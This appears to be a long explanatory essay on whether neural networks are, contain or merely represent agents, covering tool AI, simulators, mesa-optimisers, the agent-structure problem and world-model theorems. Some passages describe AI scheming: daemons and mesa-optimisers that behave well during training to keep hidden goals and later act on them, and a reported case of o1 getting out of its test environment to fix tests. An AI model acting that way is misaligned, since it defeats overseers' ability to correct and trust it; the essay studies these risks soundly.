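The first premise is true of the network itself, but the second needs support because it combines two claims. One is that a list of probabilities isn't an action. That is correct as long as nobody uses the list, but a program that picks tokens from it and runs the resulting code turns the probabilities into actions. The other is that nothing inside the network represents a goal and searches for ways to achieve it. The input and output types can't establish this, because a program that takes in a chess position and outputs a move might choose at random, consult a table, or search millions of variations for a win.

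The second premise may also rule out every agent, since an agent's policy is itself a mapping from what it has observed (its inputs) to what it does (its outputs). Anyone who defends the argument has to explain why text and probabilities differ from other inputs and outputs, or rely on something other than the input and output types.

### Four cases for AI without agency

Holden Karnofsky's case relies most on the output. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a research organisation for assuming that advanced AI would pursue goals. He proposed "tool AI" as an alternative, modelled on Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. He described a tool and an agent as programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then performs the action, while the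 tool shows it to the user along with its likely consequences.

Karnofsky's tool can therefore contain as much search as an agent. It is a tool because it reports the result instead of acting on it. Karnofsky also claimed that a tool has no reason to deceive its user, which follows if the second step only reports the calculation. But this assumes that programmers can separate the two steps, and in a trained network nobody wrote them separately.

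In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argues that a system that shows plans and one that carries them out would look much more alike inside than outside. Both need a model of the world and a way to find good plans without checking every possible one. Explaining a plan is also hard. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Designers would want a program to select explanations that people can understand, and it might then select them for their effects on people. Yudkowsky gives a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is unavoidable, and the patient gives up and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The example shows that information can be a dangerous output, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky's definition,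 because a program that merely reported its calculation wouldn't choose its words for their effect.

In Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI services, many systems each perform a bounded task, and no single agent needs to do everything. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler writes that he assumes concerns about agents are important, and he didn't conclude that agents were impossible or harmless.

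Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, rely mainly on the training objective. Their proposed "Scientist AI" consists of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. Its outputs resemble a language model's, but its training would reward good explanations of the data instead of imitating or pleasing people. The researchers don't treat this as a complete guarantee. They want a training objective that is independent of interaction with the real world. They also suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, because an election forecast, for example, might otherwise help cause the result it predicts.

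They also argue that the training objective has a single best solution, which a system is more likely to approach as it gets more computing power. This would largely determine the system's behaviour but not its computation, and a system could fall short of the best solution in many ways.

Cohen and Hutter's argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* relies on the target of imitation. It can't rely on the output type, because the systems they consider may output actions. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a human, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good one. This is an argument about safety rather than agency, though a good imitation of a person would often behave like an agent, since people do.

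### Predicting text and writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can be harder than producing it, although the phrase "it only predicts text" makes prediction sound easy. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. To write "3233, 53, 61", the writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 3233 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. For large enough primes, nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

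Other text has the same asymmetry. You can make a mistake without knowing anything about your own habits, but someone predicting which mistake you will make has to know them well. A scientist writes down experimental results after seeing them, while a model has to predict them from the text so far. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

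One commenter objected that this compares different kinds of things. A task's difficulty isn't defined until we say how well a system must perform it. Perfectly predicting the signals from a human retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet, yet people function with brains that do it imperfectly. The commenter thought we should look at a system's architecture and resource limits instead of the difficulty of its task. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, but that tells us little about which is more capable overall. Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting the claim that a system trained to imitate people can't acquire abilities that people lack. The two agreed on this narrower point.

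A later review objected that the post's claim in its title, that the models *are* predictors, doesn't follow from its argument that the training *task* is prediction. The argument does remove one reason to think that a text predictor must be simple inside. However, factoring a number requires an algorithm, which can work without aims in the outside world.

The review also pointed out that developers now use other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward. The objective changes from predicting text to achieving results, while the input-output type stays the same. The model still takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token, but those probabilities now reflect which tokens tended to lead to reward as well as what would come next in existing text.

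### The simulator view

*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a text predictor as a simulator, a rule for continuing text, rather than as a tool or an agent. It calls the characters in the text "simulacra". The essay compares the predictor to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks without sharing anyone's goals. If a prompt describes a desperate smuggler, the model may plan a route and work out whom to bribe. With another prompt, the same model could write the part of the customs officer trying to catch the smuggler.

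The essay makes the general claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of the model's own power. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or to an engine that might drive them.

The simulator's training gives one reason to think that it doesn't share its characters' goals. During pure prediction training, the model continues passages that people have already written, and its outputs never affect what it reads next, so training gives it no direct incentive to steer the text towards any outcome. This reason is weaker if the model was later trained with reinforcement learning on its own outputs. Conjecture also limits its claim to networks that have acquired the objective of prediction, and success on training text doesn't guarantee that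 a network has done so.

Even if the view is right, the characters can do harm. If a program carries out the smuggler's plans, the effects are the same whether or not the network shares the smuggler's goals.

### Why tools may not stay tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools are under economic pressure to become agents because people usually want results more than advice. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed of the process, while a competitor who removes the person doesn't have that limit.

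Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do everything a tool does by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. When acting does help, the agent can do better by running experiments or looking for the data it most needs. Gwern extends the argument to choices within a computation, such as which parts of an input deserve attention. This is a very broad sense of "action", since an attention layer can give more weight to one word than another without representing any outcome in the world.

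According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool that looks for the best plan within its owner's resources has to count itself among those resources, so the plan it recommends may be to use it as an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

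Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading AI companies as focused on building general-purpose agents. But commercial pressure to sell agents isn't evidence that a particular network contains one, since a company can also build an agent by combining a network with other software.

### Function approximators and little cars

Zack Davis expects this second route. *Deep Learning is Function Approximation* (Davis, 2024) describes neural networks as a way of fitting curves to data and uses computer games as an example. An earlier method for learning games kept a table with a row for each game state and a column for each action. Each cell held an estimate of the future score. The table is useless for Pong, because positions and speeds vary continuously and exactly the same state almost never recurs. In 2013, researchers replaced the table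 with a network that could estimate scores for new states. The complete program learns to win, but the network's role within it is to approximate a function. The Go program AlphaGo likewise uses networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, while a separate algorithm does the search.

Davis points out that a straight line fitted to data by minimising squared error contains no representation of squared error. He sees no more reason to assume that training a network puts an agent with goals inside it. He quotes the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compared the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars, because otherwise they couldn't move forward.

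Davis concedes that functions are so general that a function approximator might implement an agent. He also thinks an approximator can be dangerous even if it doesn't implement one. Suppose a network estimates how much each action will add to a bank account, and another program searches for the action with the highest estimate. If that action is fraudulent, the system will commit fraud, even though the network's estimates are just what its makers would expect.

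One reader replied that "function approximator" leaves out how the network calculates the function. Looking ahead is so useful in chess that we should expect a network that plays well to do something like it. Evidence from the chess network Leela supports this reply. A network that has to find good moves without an outside search program may need to do some of the searching itself.

Another reader questioned whether we know enough about training to predict what it will produce. Networks struggle to learn parity from noisy examples, even though a tiny circuit can compute it, but they learned to predict how proteins fold, a problem scientists had failed to solve for decades. We would need a measure of simplicity on which parity is complicated and protein folding is simple, and nobody has one. Calling a network a function approximator therefore gives us little reason either to expect search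 inside it or to rule it out.

### Whether compression favours an internal agent

Trained networks are compressed circuits, so we might ask whether being small makes a circuit more or less likely to contain an agent. In *Open question*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a process with its own goals that happens to be motivated to solve the problem. If you search for a program that has predicted well in the past, you might find a daemon that predicts well because the search keeps only good predictors. It might later give false predictions that serve its goals.

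Christiano suspects that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon of this kind. Suppose a circuit uses 1,000 gates to work out an answer and another 200 to decide whether giving it would serve the circuit's goals. If the decision is "yes" on every input in the problem, we can replace those 200 gates with a constant "yes". The new circuit solves the problem with fewer gates, so the original wasn't the smallest. Proving this for all circuits would be harder, because the two calculations may not use separate gates. In an extreme case, the daemon might be encrypted so well that no efficient procedure could find the gates to remove.

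Wei Dai, one of several commenters who proposed counterexamples, pointed to evolution, which gave people desires for tasty food and for friends because working out from scratch how to leave the most descendants would take too much computation. The smallest circuit that reproduced as successfully as our ancestors might also pursue such subgoals directly, and would keep doing so in environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and distinguished daemons whose goal leads to the desired result, as eating leads to reproduction, from daemons that produce the result as a means to some further goal. Only the second kind uses gates to decide whether to cooperate, so his argument applies only to that kind.

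Some problems explicitly require simulating an agent. Suppose a circuit must list the first steps of any Turing machine described in its input. If that machine simulates a person, even the smallest circuit must simulate that person. Christiano expected that a theorem would have to exclude such problems, but he could not define them cleanly. Another commenter considered a circuit that predicts an agent that makes random errors. The smallest circuit that predicts well enough might omit the errors, and so pursue the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does.

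A later comment accepts a more general counterexample. The smallest circuit might contain its own learning process, which might produce a deceptive daemon. It isn't clear whether the daemon could then be attributed to the search for small circuits, since the learning process inside the circuit might not select for small size.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when ordinary training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on a criterion represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good weights. If it finds a network that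 also searches according to some criterion, the researchers call that network a mesa-optimiser. The network's criterion may differ from the training objective. For example, if every door in a set of training mazes is red, a network that looks for doors and one that looks for red things can do equally well in those mazes.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said we should expect training to find such networks because search is relatively simple and generalises well. This is compatible with Christiano's intuition, which concerns a different kind of size. A short program can unroll into a very large circuit, so a preference for short descriptions favours search, while a preference for few gates can count against it. Christiano notes that almost all realistic training favours simplicity, for instance by using the same weights in many places. But transformers usually don't share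 weights between layers, which makes a search that extends over many layers harder to learn. A preference for compression can therefore make search more or less likely, and Hubinger and colleagues describe the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as "very poorly understood".

Their paper also describes a mesa-optimiser that behaves well during training so that training won't change its goal, and pursues that goal later. Cohen and Hutter think an imitation learner is unlikely to contain one. To imitate well, the network needs a part that computes what a human would do. During training, the scheming part would only pass this answer on, which a constant could do just as well. Training should therefore replace the scheming part or put it to better use. This resembles Christiano's argument about saving gates, and Cohen and Hutter admit it isn't conclusive. They also object that the examples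 in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Many current models have had both kinds of training, so an argument about pure imitators doesn't settle the question for them.

### Being, containing and representing an agent

People who argue about agents in networks may have any of three claims in mind:

- **The network is an agent.** It chooses its outputs by searching for those that serve a goal. Hubinger and colleagues mean something close to this by a mesa-optimiser, and they stress that they don't mean a separate agent hidden inside the network.
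- **The network contains an agent.** One part of it has a goal and searches for ways to achieve it, perhaps by influencing the network's output. The scheming part that Cohen and Hutter discuss is an example.
- **The network represents an agent in order to predict it.** It has information about somebody's goals and beliefs, and uses this to work out what they will do or write.

Evidence for the third claim doesn't establish the other two. A detective can work out what a burglar wants without wanting it too, and Bengio and colleagues argue that scientists can model agents without the model being an agent. But a very detailed representation of a planner may have to do some planning, and it can then be hard to tell whether the network represents an agent or contains one.

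Cohen and Hutter discuss this case in their reply to an argument they attribute to Yudkowsky. The argument is that a system that can simulate human planning must contain a planning subroutine, which will discover that it could best achieve its ends by controlling people. They answer that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the available actions are keystrokes, the subroutine may return a list of emails to send, but no computers get made unless something sends them. To act for itself, the subroutine would have to plan with a different set of actions, such as writing particular values into the computer's memory, and imitating human plans doesn't require this.

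The distinction between computing a plan and carrying it out is sound, but it depends on what the rest of the system does. If a user asks a language model to play an office manager and connects it to an email account, the software sends whatever emails the model writes. The manager's plan then takes effect even if the network only represents the manager. Cohen and Hutter could reply that the plan will be one a human might make, but that depends on how accurate the imitation is.

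Interventions could help separate the three claims. Suppose researchers found the internal values that represent a character's goal and changed them. If the network only represents the character, its predictions about that character should change much more than its answers to unrelated questions. If the goal is the network's own, the change should affect its choices across many tasks. The results could still be ambiguous, because a network might use the same features to represent its own goals and other people's.

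A system's input-output type does limit the channels through which it can act. A model that outputs only text can't move money or delete a file unless a person or a program responds to the text. This gives people a chance to check what it recommends, as Karnofsky wanted. But a developer can remove that check by connecting the model to a program that runs its commands, without changing the weights. Given the same text, the network performs the same computation before and after the connection, so any search for ways to achieve a goal already took place when the model could only print its answers.

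## Whether agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure

In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. This question is now known as the agent-structure problem. For example, if a language model with an email account reliably brings about some outcome, can we infer that something inside it represents the outcome and searches for ways to reach it? According to LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page, the structure in question usually involves some search procedure.

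Agent-like behaviour here means behaviour that reliably brings about some outcome across varied circumstances. Agent-like structure means internal parts that represent a goal, model the world, and search for actions that serve the goal. Garrabrant warned that he had no settled definition of either term. If we define agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only agent-like structure can produce, then the behaviour requires the structure by definition, and we learn nothing. He wanted definitions under which the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure would be both true and useful, and he mostly doubted that they exist.

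### Structure in the causal history

A lookup table like the one that controls Block's robot seems to be a counterexample. Garrabrant replied that something has to produce the table, and that producing a table that behaves like an agent may require something with agent-like structure. His longer conjecture therefore allows the structure to be in the program itself, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to your attention.

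The last of these addresses the case of a table that nobody designed. A very short program could print every possible table of a given size, and one of them would play superb chess. But whoever shows you that table must have had some way of picking it out, as in Yudkowsky's version of the case.

Evolution is a harder case. A Sphex wasp always responds to the same stimulus in the same way, so it may not search for anything, but its behaviour came from natural selection among many ancestral variants. Garrabrant wanted a definition of agent-like structure general enough to include evolution. He also suspected that evolution can't get much further than wasp-like routines without producing creatures that do some optimising themselves. But a very broad definition makes the conjecture almost a truism. If any information about the world counts as a world model, and any process that yields information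 about outcomes counts as search, then nothing can hit a target reliably without them.

The conjecture accommodates the counterexample, but we can no longer use it to locate the structure. Every language model has human agents in its causal history, because people wrote its training text, so the conjecture would hold for the model even if it had no agent-like structure. To learn about the model itself, we need a condition that excludes systems that only store the results of somebody else's search.

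### A limit on size

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposed such a condition after leading a small team on the problem. (One member, Alfred Harwood, later derived the bound on the size of lookup tables.) In Altair's working hypothesis, an agent has a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values that picks the best outcome. The idea is to start with all kinds of policies and discard the rest until only agents remain:

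1. Choose a varied class of environments, because simple ones reward simple tricks. If every environment is a maze without loops, "stay against the left wall" always works.
2. Run every policy in every environment for some number of steps, and discard those that perform too far below the ideal.
3. Discard every policy whose description is longer than some limit. This removes lookup tables, because their size grows exponentially with the number of steps.
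4. Repeat this with longer runs, higher standards and a tighter limit on length. The limit must still leave room for a real agent, or no policy that performs well will survive.

Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent-like structure a network must have, based on its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did. Altair acknowledges that this is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined the amount of agent-like structure. The idea may also be false, since some compact policies might perform perfectly without any such structure. Limiting a policy's length doesn't obviously exclude a large collection of heuristics like the one that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic. Altair expects agents to outperform heuristics in long runs, which is plausible, but a theorem would have to prove it.

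Other researchers have attempted something more modest. They have tried to prove that good performance requires one part of the structure, the world model.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt to infer structure from behaviour is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that the two have matching structures. By 2024, when Harwood wrote *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the paper had over 1,700 citations, but researchers still disagreed about whether it proves this claim.

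In the theorem, a regulator observes the state of a system and takes an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator minimises the outcome's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, and uses no unnecessary randomness.

Conant and Ashby proved that a good regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose that half of the time the outcome is A whatever the regulator does, and the other half of the time the regulator can choose between A and B. If it chooses by tossing a coin, A happens 75% of the time and the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If it always chooses A, the entropy is zero.

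A good regulator's actions are therefore a function of the system's state, and this function is the "model" in the paper's title. But the function can be trivial. Suppose closing a house's shutters keeps its rooms at the same temperature in any weather. A regulator that always closes them is perfect by this standard, yet its actions contain no information about the weather. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the original paper might have the "most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, similarly objects that the theorem's definition of an internal model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one.

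*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) extended the result to regulators that see only part of the system and to outcomes that are partly random. A good regulator still takes one action for each observation. It also takes the same action after any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the state of the system. For example, if dark clouds and a falling barometer each mean a 70% chance of a storm, the regulator responds to both the same way. It therefore behaves as if it calculated the chance of a storm and acted only on that number.

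This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, but Harwood emphasises that the theorem is about behaviour, not structure. A table with "close the shutters" in both rows also satisfies it. One reader objected that the theorem doesn't describe regulation. Low entropy doesn't require any particular temperature, so a house always at 50 degrees does as well as one always at 20. An ordinary thermostat regulates temperature without a model, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because the thermostat responds to the temperature it controls. Harwood accepted that the set-up was a toy model with little practical use.

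Wentworth also gives conditions under which the best and smallest regulator must build an internal model. The main one is an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the regulator can pass on from its observations. This result constrains internal structure, but trained networks are rarely the best or smallest systems for their tasks.

### Adapting to interventions

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a much stronger result, about agents that still do well when somebody changes their environment. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains the idea with a thermostat. If you connect the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already too cold. To succeed after many such changes, a system would need information about what each part of its environment does.

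The theorem concerns a single decision in an environment described by a causal network, which shows which variables directly influence others. An experimenter can set a variable to some value, change it according to a rule, or hide some of the agent's observations. The agent is told about each change. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible one. If its regret is at most δ after every such intervention, in almost all of these environments its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. For small δ, the model's maximum error grows in proportion to δ. If δ is zero, the choices determine exactly which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

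The proof uses the points at which the agent switches between actions. Suppose a medical program chooses between two drugs. Drug B cures half of all patients, and drug A works only on patients with a certain gene. The program has no data on which patients have the gene. We raise the share of patients who have it, and the program switches from B to A when the share reaches 0.625. At that point the two drugs must be equally good by the program's standards. If x is the cure rate of drug A among patients with the gene, then 0.625x = 0.5, so x = 0.8. The full procedure repeats this with many interventions until there are enough equations to find all the probabilities.

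The theorem assumes that we know what the agent's score depends on and that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that affect the score. Levine points out that it also leaves open whether anything inside the agent represents the causal model.

### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which state it is in. In each state it chooses between two or more actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. By a world model they mean an estimate, with limited error, of each of these transition probabilities.

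The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out five repair steps in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so the robot's goal has depth five.

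An agent is a policy that takes in a goal and everything that has happened so far, and outputs an action. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If δ = 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. The researchers call this a regret bound and make no assumptions about the agent's training or architecture.

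For any n greater than 1, the theorem states that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If δ is very small and n is very large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n plus 1/n.

### Recovering one probability

Suppose a robot works in a building with a door that sticks. When the robot pushes the door, it opens with a probability of 0.3, which we want to find out. We offer the robot a goal with two alternatives:

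- Show a green light, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Show a red light, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can take as long as it likes to return to the closed door between pushes, so its success depends only on how often the door opens. We can calculate the chances for each k:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better light |
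|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Red |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Red |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Green |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10 = 0.3. We can tell which alternative the robot has chosen from the first light it shows for each goal, so we don't have to watch it push the door.

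We were lucky to get exactly the right answer, because with ten pushes the estimate is always a multiple of 0.1. A robot in a building where the probability was 0.33 would switch at the same point. Richens and colleagues' published algorithm first subtracts a half from the switching point, which gives 0.25. Each push involves two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result, so ten pushes and the light make a depth of 21. For a perfect robot, the theorem guarantees an error of at most √(0.42/20), or about 0.145.

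Now suppose δ = 0.5, so the robot only has to do half as well as possible. It may show green at k = 2, because 0.383 is more than half of 0.617, and red at k = 3, because 0.350 is more than half of 0.650. It still has to show red at k = 1 and green at k = 4, so it first shows green at 2, 3 or 4, and our estimate is between 0.2 and 0.4. The guaranteed limit on the error rises to about 0.205.

An accurate model requires very long goals. Even a perfect agent would have to handle goals of depth 4,201, with 2,100 pushes, to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for this door. The estimate is also poor for rare events. If the door opened only once in a thousand pushes, the limit on the error at depth 21 would be about 0.01, ten times the probability, and our estimate would be zero. An agent can meet the theorem's condition while knowing nothing about events this rare.

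Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, so the procedure can work even when the proof doesn't apply. However, they had built the agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model that is already there, but it provides little evidence about agents not designed to have one.

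### Goals that end after one step

For n = 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues proved that no other procedure could do better for an agent that pursues only immediate goals, which it must achieve with its next state. To choose between two doors, such an agent only needs to know which is more likely to open, so it makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

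Knowing the agent's choice for every possible immediate goal wouldn't help either. All the actions might have the same effects, and then every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the policy is compatible with any value of any single transition probability. Longer goals avoid this problem because they can make the best choice depend on the value of a transition probability. For example, more than three openings in ten pushes is a better bet than three or fewer only if the probability of an opening on each push is above roughly 0.36.

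Adapting to interventions requires even more knowledge than pursuing long goals. Suppose a machine's temperature and its warning lamp change in the same step. An agent can plan well if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, even if it doesn't know whether the heat turns on the lamp or the lamp heats the machine. But once somebody disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know which causes which.

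### What it means to contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* proves that someone who sets an agent's goals and observes its choices can calculate the transition probabilities of its environment. The procedure uses only the agent's policy, so it gives the same result for any two systems with the same policy, however they work inside. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent has an internal model that it consults, as the title might suggest.

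One of those systems could be a lookup table. We could build it by giving a perfect agent every goal of depth n or less and recording its action after every possible history up to some length. Some goals allow unlimited time, so a finite table will occasionally have no entry for a history that is too long, but for any δ above zero a large enough table succeeds often enough. The table then satisfies the theorem's condition, so it contains a world model in the theorem's sense. But facts about the world can be recoverable from a table without being used to look up an answer. An astronomer could work out facts about the moon's motion from a tide table, for example, but a sailor doesn't use those facts when looking up the time of high water.

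Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. For some purposes their procedure has an advantage, because it works even if a company keeps a network's weights secret. It also avoids the doubt that arose over the first Othello-GPT probes, since it uses no probe that might be computing the result itself instead of reading it from the network.

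Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, reply that a lookup table would be infeasible in any complex environment and, given a new kind of goal, could only interpolate crudely between its entries. They conclude that a successful agent must predict the outcomes of its possible actions as it goes along.

Size does rule out the table, as they say, but their conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can be much smaller than the table without predicting the outcome of each action. To choose the right light, our robot only has to store the number 3 and compare it with k, without calculating any of the probabilities above. It also has to find its way back to the door, but in an environment with 20 states, a list of which action to take in each state to reach each other state has at most 400 entries. With this list and up to 2,000 stored thresholds,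 one for each combination of state, action and next state, a robot could do as well as possible on every ten-push goal that the recovery procedure uses. We could recover a world model from its choices, even though it would never compare possible futures. Somebody had to work out the list and the thresholds, so there may well be search in the robot's causal history, as Garrabrant's conjecture allows.

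The proof uses only these goals, but the theorem's condition covers every combination of sub-goals up to depth n. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so storing an answer for each soon becomes impractical. We can reasonably expect a compact system that handles them all to do something like planning. This is an assumption about which computations are efficient, though, and proving it would be major progress towards the theorem that Altair wants.

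### What remains unproved

The two theorems establish that broad competence, precisely defined, implies a world model that we can recover from behaviour, but they don't apply directly to current AI systems. The agents in the 2025 theorem see the complete state of their environment, and Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent with partial information would have to learn about the parts it can't see. Their agents also always make the same choice in the same situation, whereas language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Levine lists a related open problem for the 2024 theorem, which is how many randomly sampled choices we would need to recover the causal model to a given accuracy. He also asks what variables a recovered model should use, since two models that make identical predictions might divide up the world differently.

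Neither theorem implies that the agent uses its world model to search, or that it has a single goal. In the 2025 theorem, the agent has to do well at each new goal the experimenter gives it. In the 2024 theorem, we already know what the agent's score depends on. Levine notes that if we know neither the goal nor the world model, we can't determine both from behaviour without further assumptions. Someone who takes an umbrella on a clear morning may expect rain and want to stay dry, or may expect sunshine and want shade.

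## What behaviour leaves open about a system's goals

The person with the umbrella might also be bad at getting what they want. Perhaps they hope to get wet, expect rain, and take the umbrella by mistake. To infer a goal from behaviour, we have to assume something about how the system turns its goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how little we can infer without such an assumption.

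We can divide an agent into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the agent wants. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The two parts explain an observed policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

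Their first theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the observed policy. More observation wouldn't help identify the reward function, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

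### A robot with three possible goals

Suppose a robot sweeps the floor when it is dirty and waits when it is clean. Let R be a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the robot actually does and 0 to the alternative:

| Floor | Action | Does the robot do this? | R | −R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | Sweep | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Dirty | Wait | No | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Sweep | No | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | Wait | Yes | 1 | −1 |

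At least three explanations fit this policy perfectly:

- The robot is rational and has the reward function R. It always takes the action with the highest reward.
- The robot is anti-rational and has the opposite reward function, −R. It always takes the action with the lowest reward, which is again to sweep dirty floors and leave clean ones alone.
- The robot has no goal. Its reward function is 0 everywhere, and its planner returns the same policy whatever reward function we give it.

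All three make the same predictions, but the choice between them matters if somebody changes the robot. If an engineer installed a perfect planner and left the reward function alone, the robot would carry on as before under the first account. Under the second, it would start to sweep clean floors and ignore dirty ones, and under the third, it would no longer have any reason to prefer one action to another. The choice also matters to anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants. This was the main concern of Armstrong and Mindermann, who had in mind machines that try to learn people's preferences by watching them.

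### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates its planner and reward function. They argue as follows:

1. Any explanation of a policy also gives us a way to generate the policy, since we can run the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
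2. We can build each of the robot's three explanations from its policy with a few extra lines of code. To compute R, for instance, a program runs the policy and checks whether the action matches. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
3. A realistic explanation of a person would probably be longer, because it has to say which of their choices are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are.

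The third step is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete policy includes what each person would pay, but it doesn't show how much of that price comes from taste and how much from bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may give different answers if you ask the questions in a different order.

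Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any explanation gives another that predicts the same behaviour and is longer by only two minus signs. This is a problem even for well-designed agents. We can explain a chess program's play by saying that it searches for moves that lead to a win, but it takes only a slightly longer explanation to say that it wants to lose and always picks the worst moves for losing.

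Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Counting computing time as well as length would not rule out the explanation without a goal, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would not solve the problem either, because we could use the explanation without a goal in some situations and the rational one in the others, and adjust the proportions until the planner and the reward function match in complexity.

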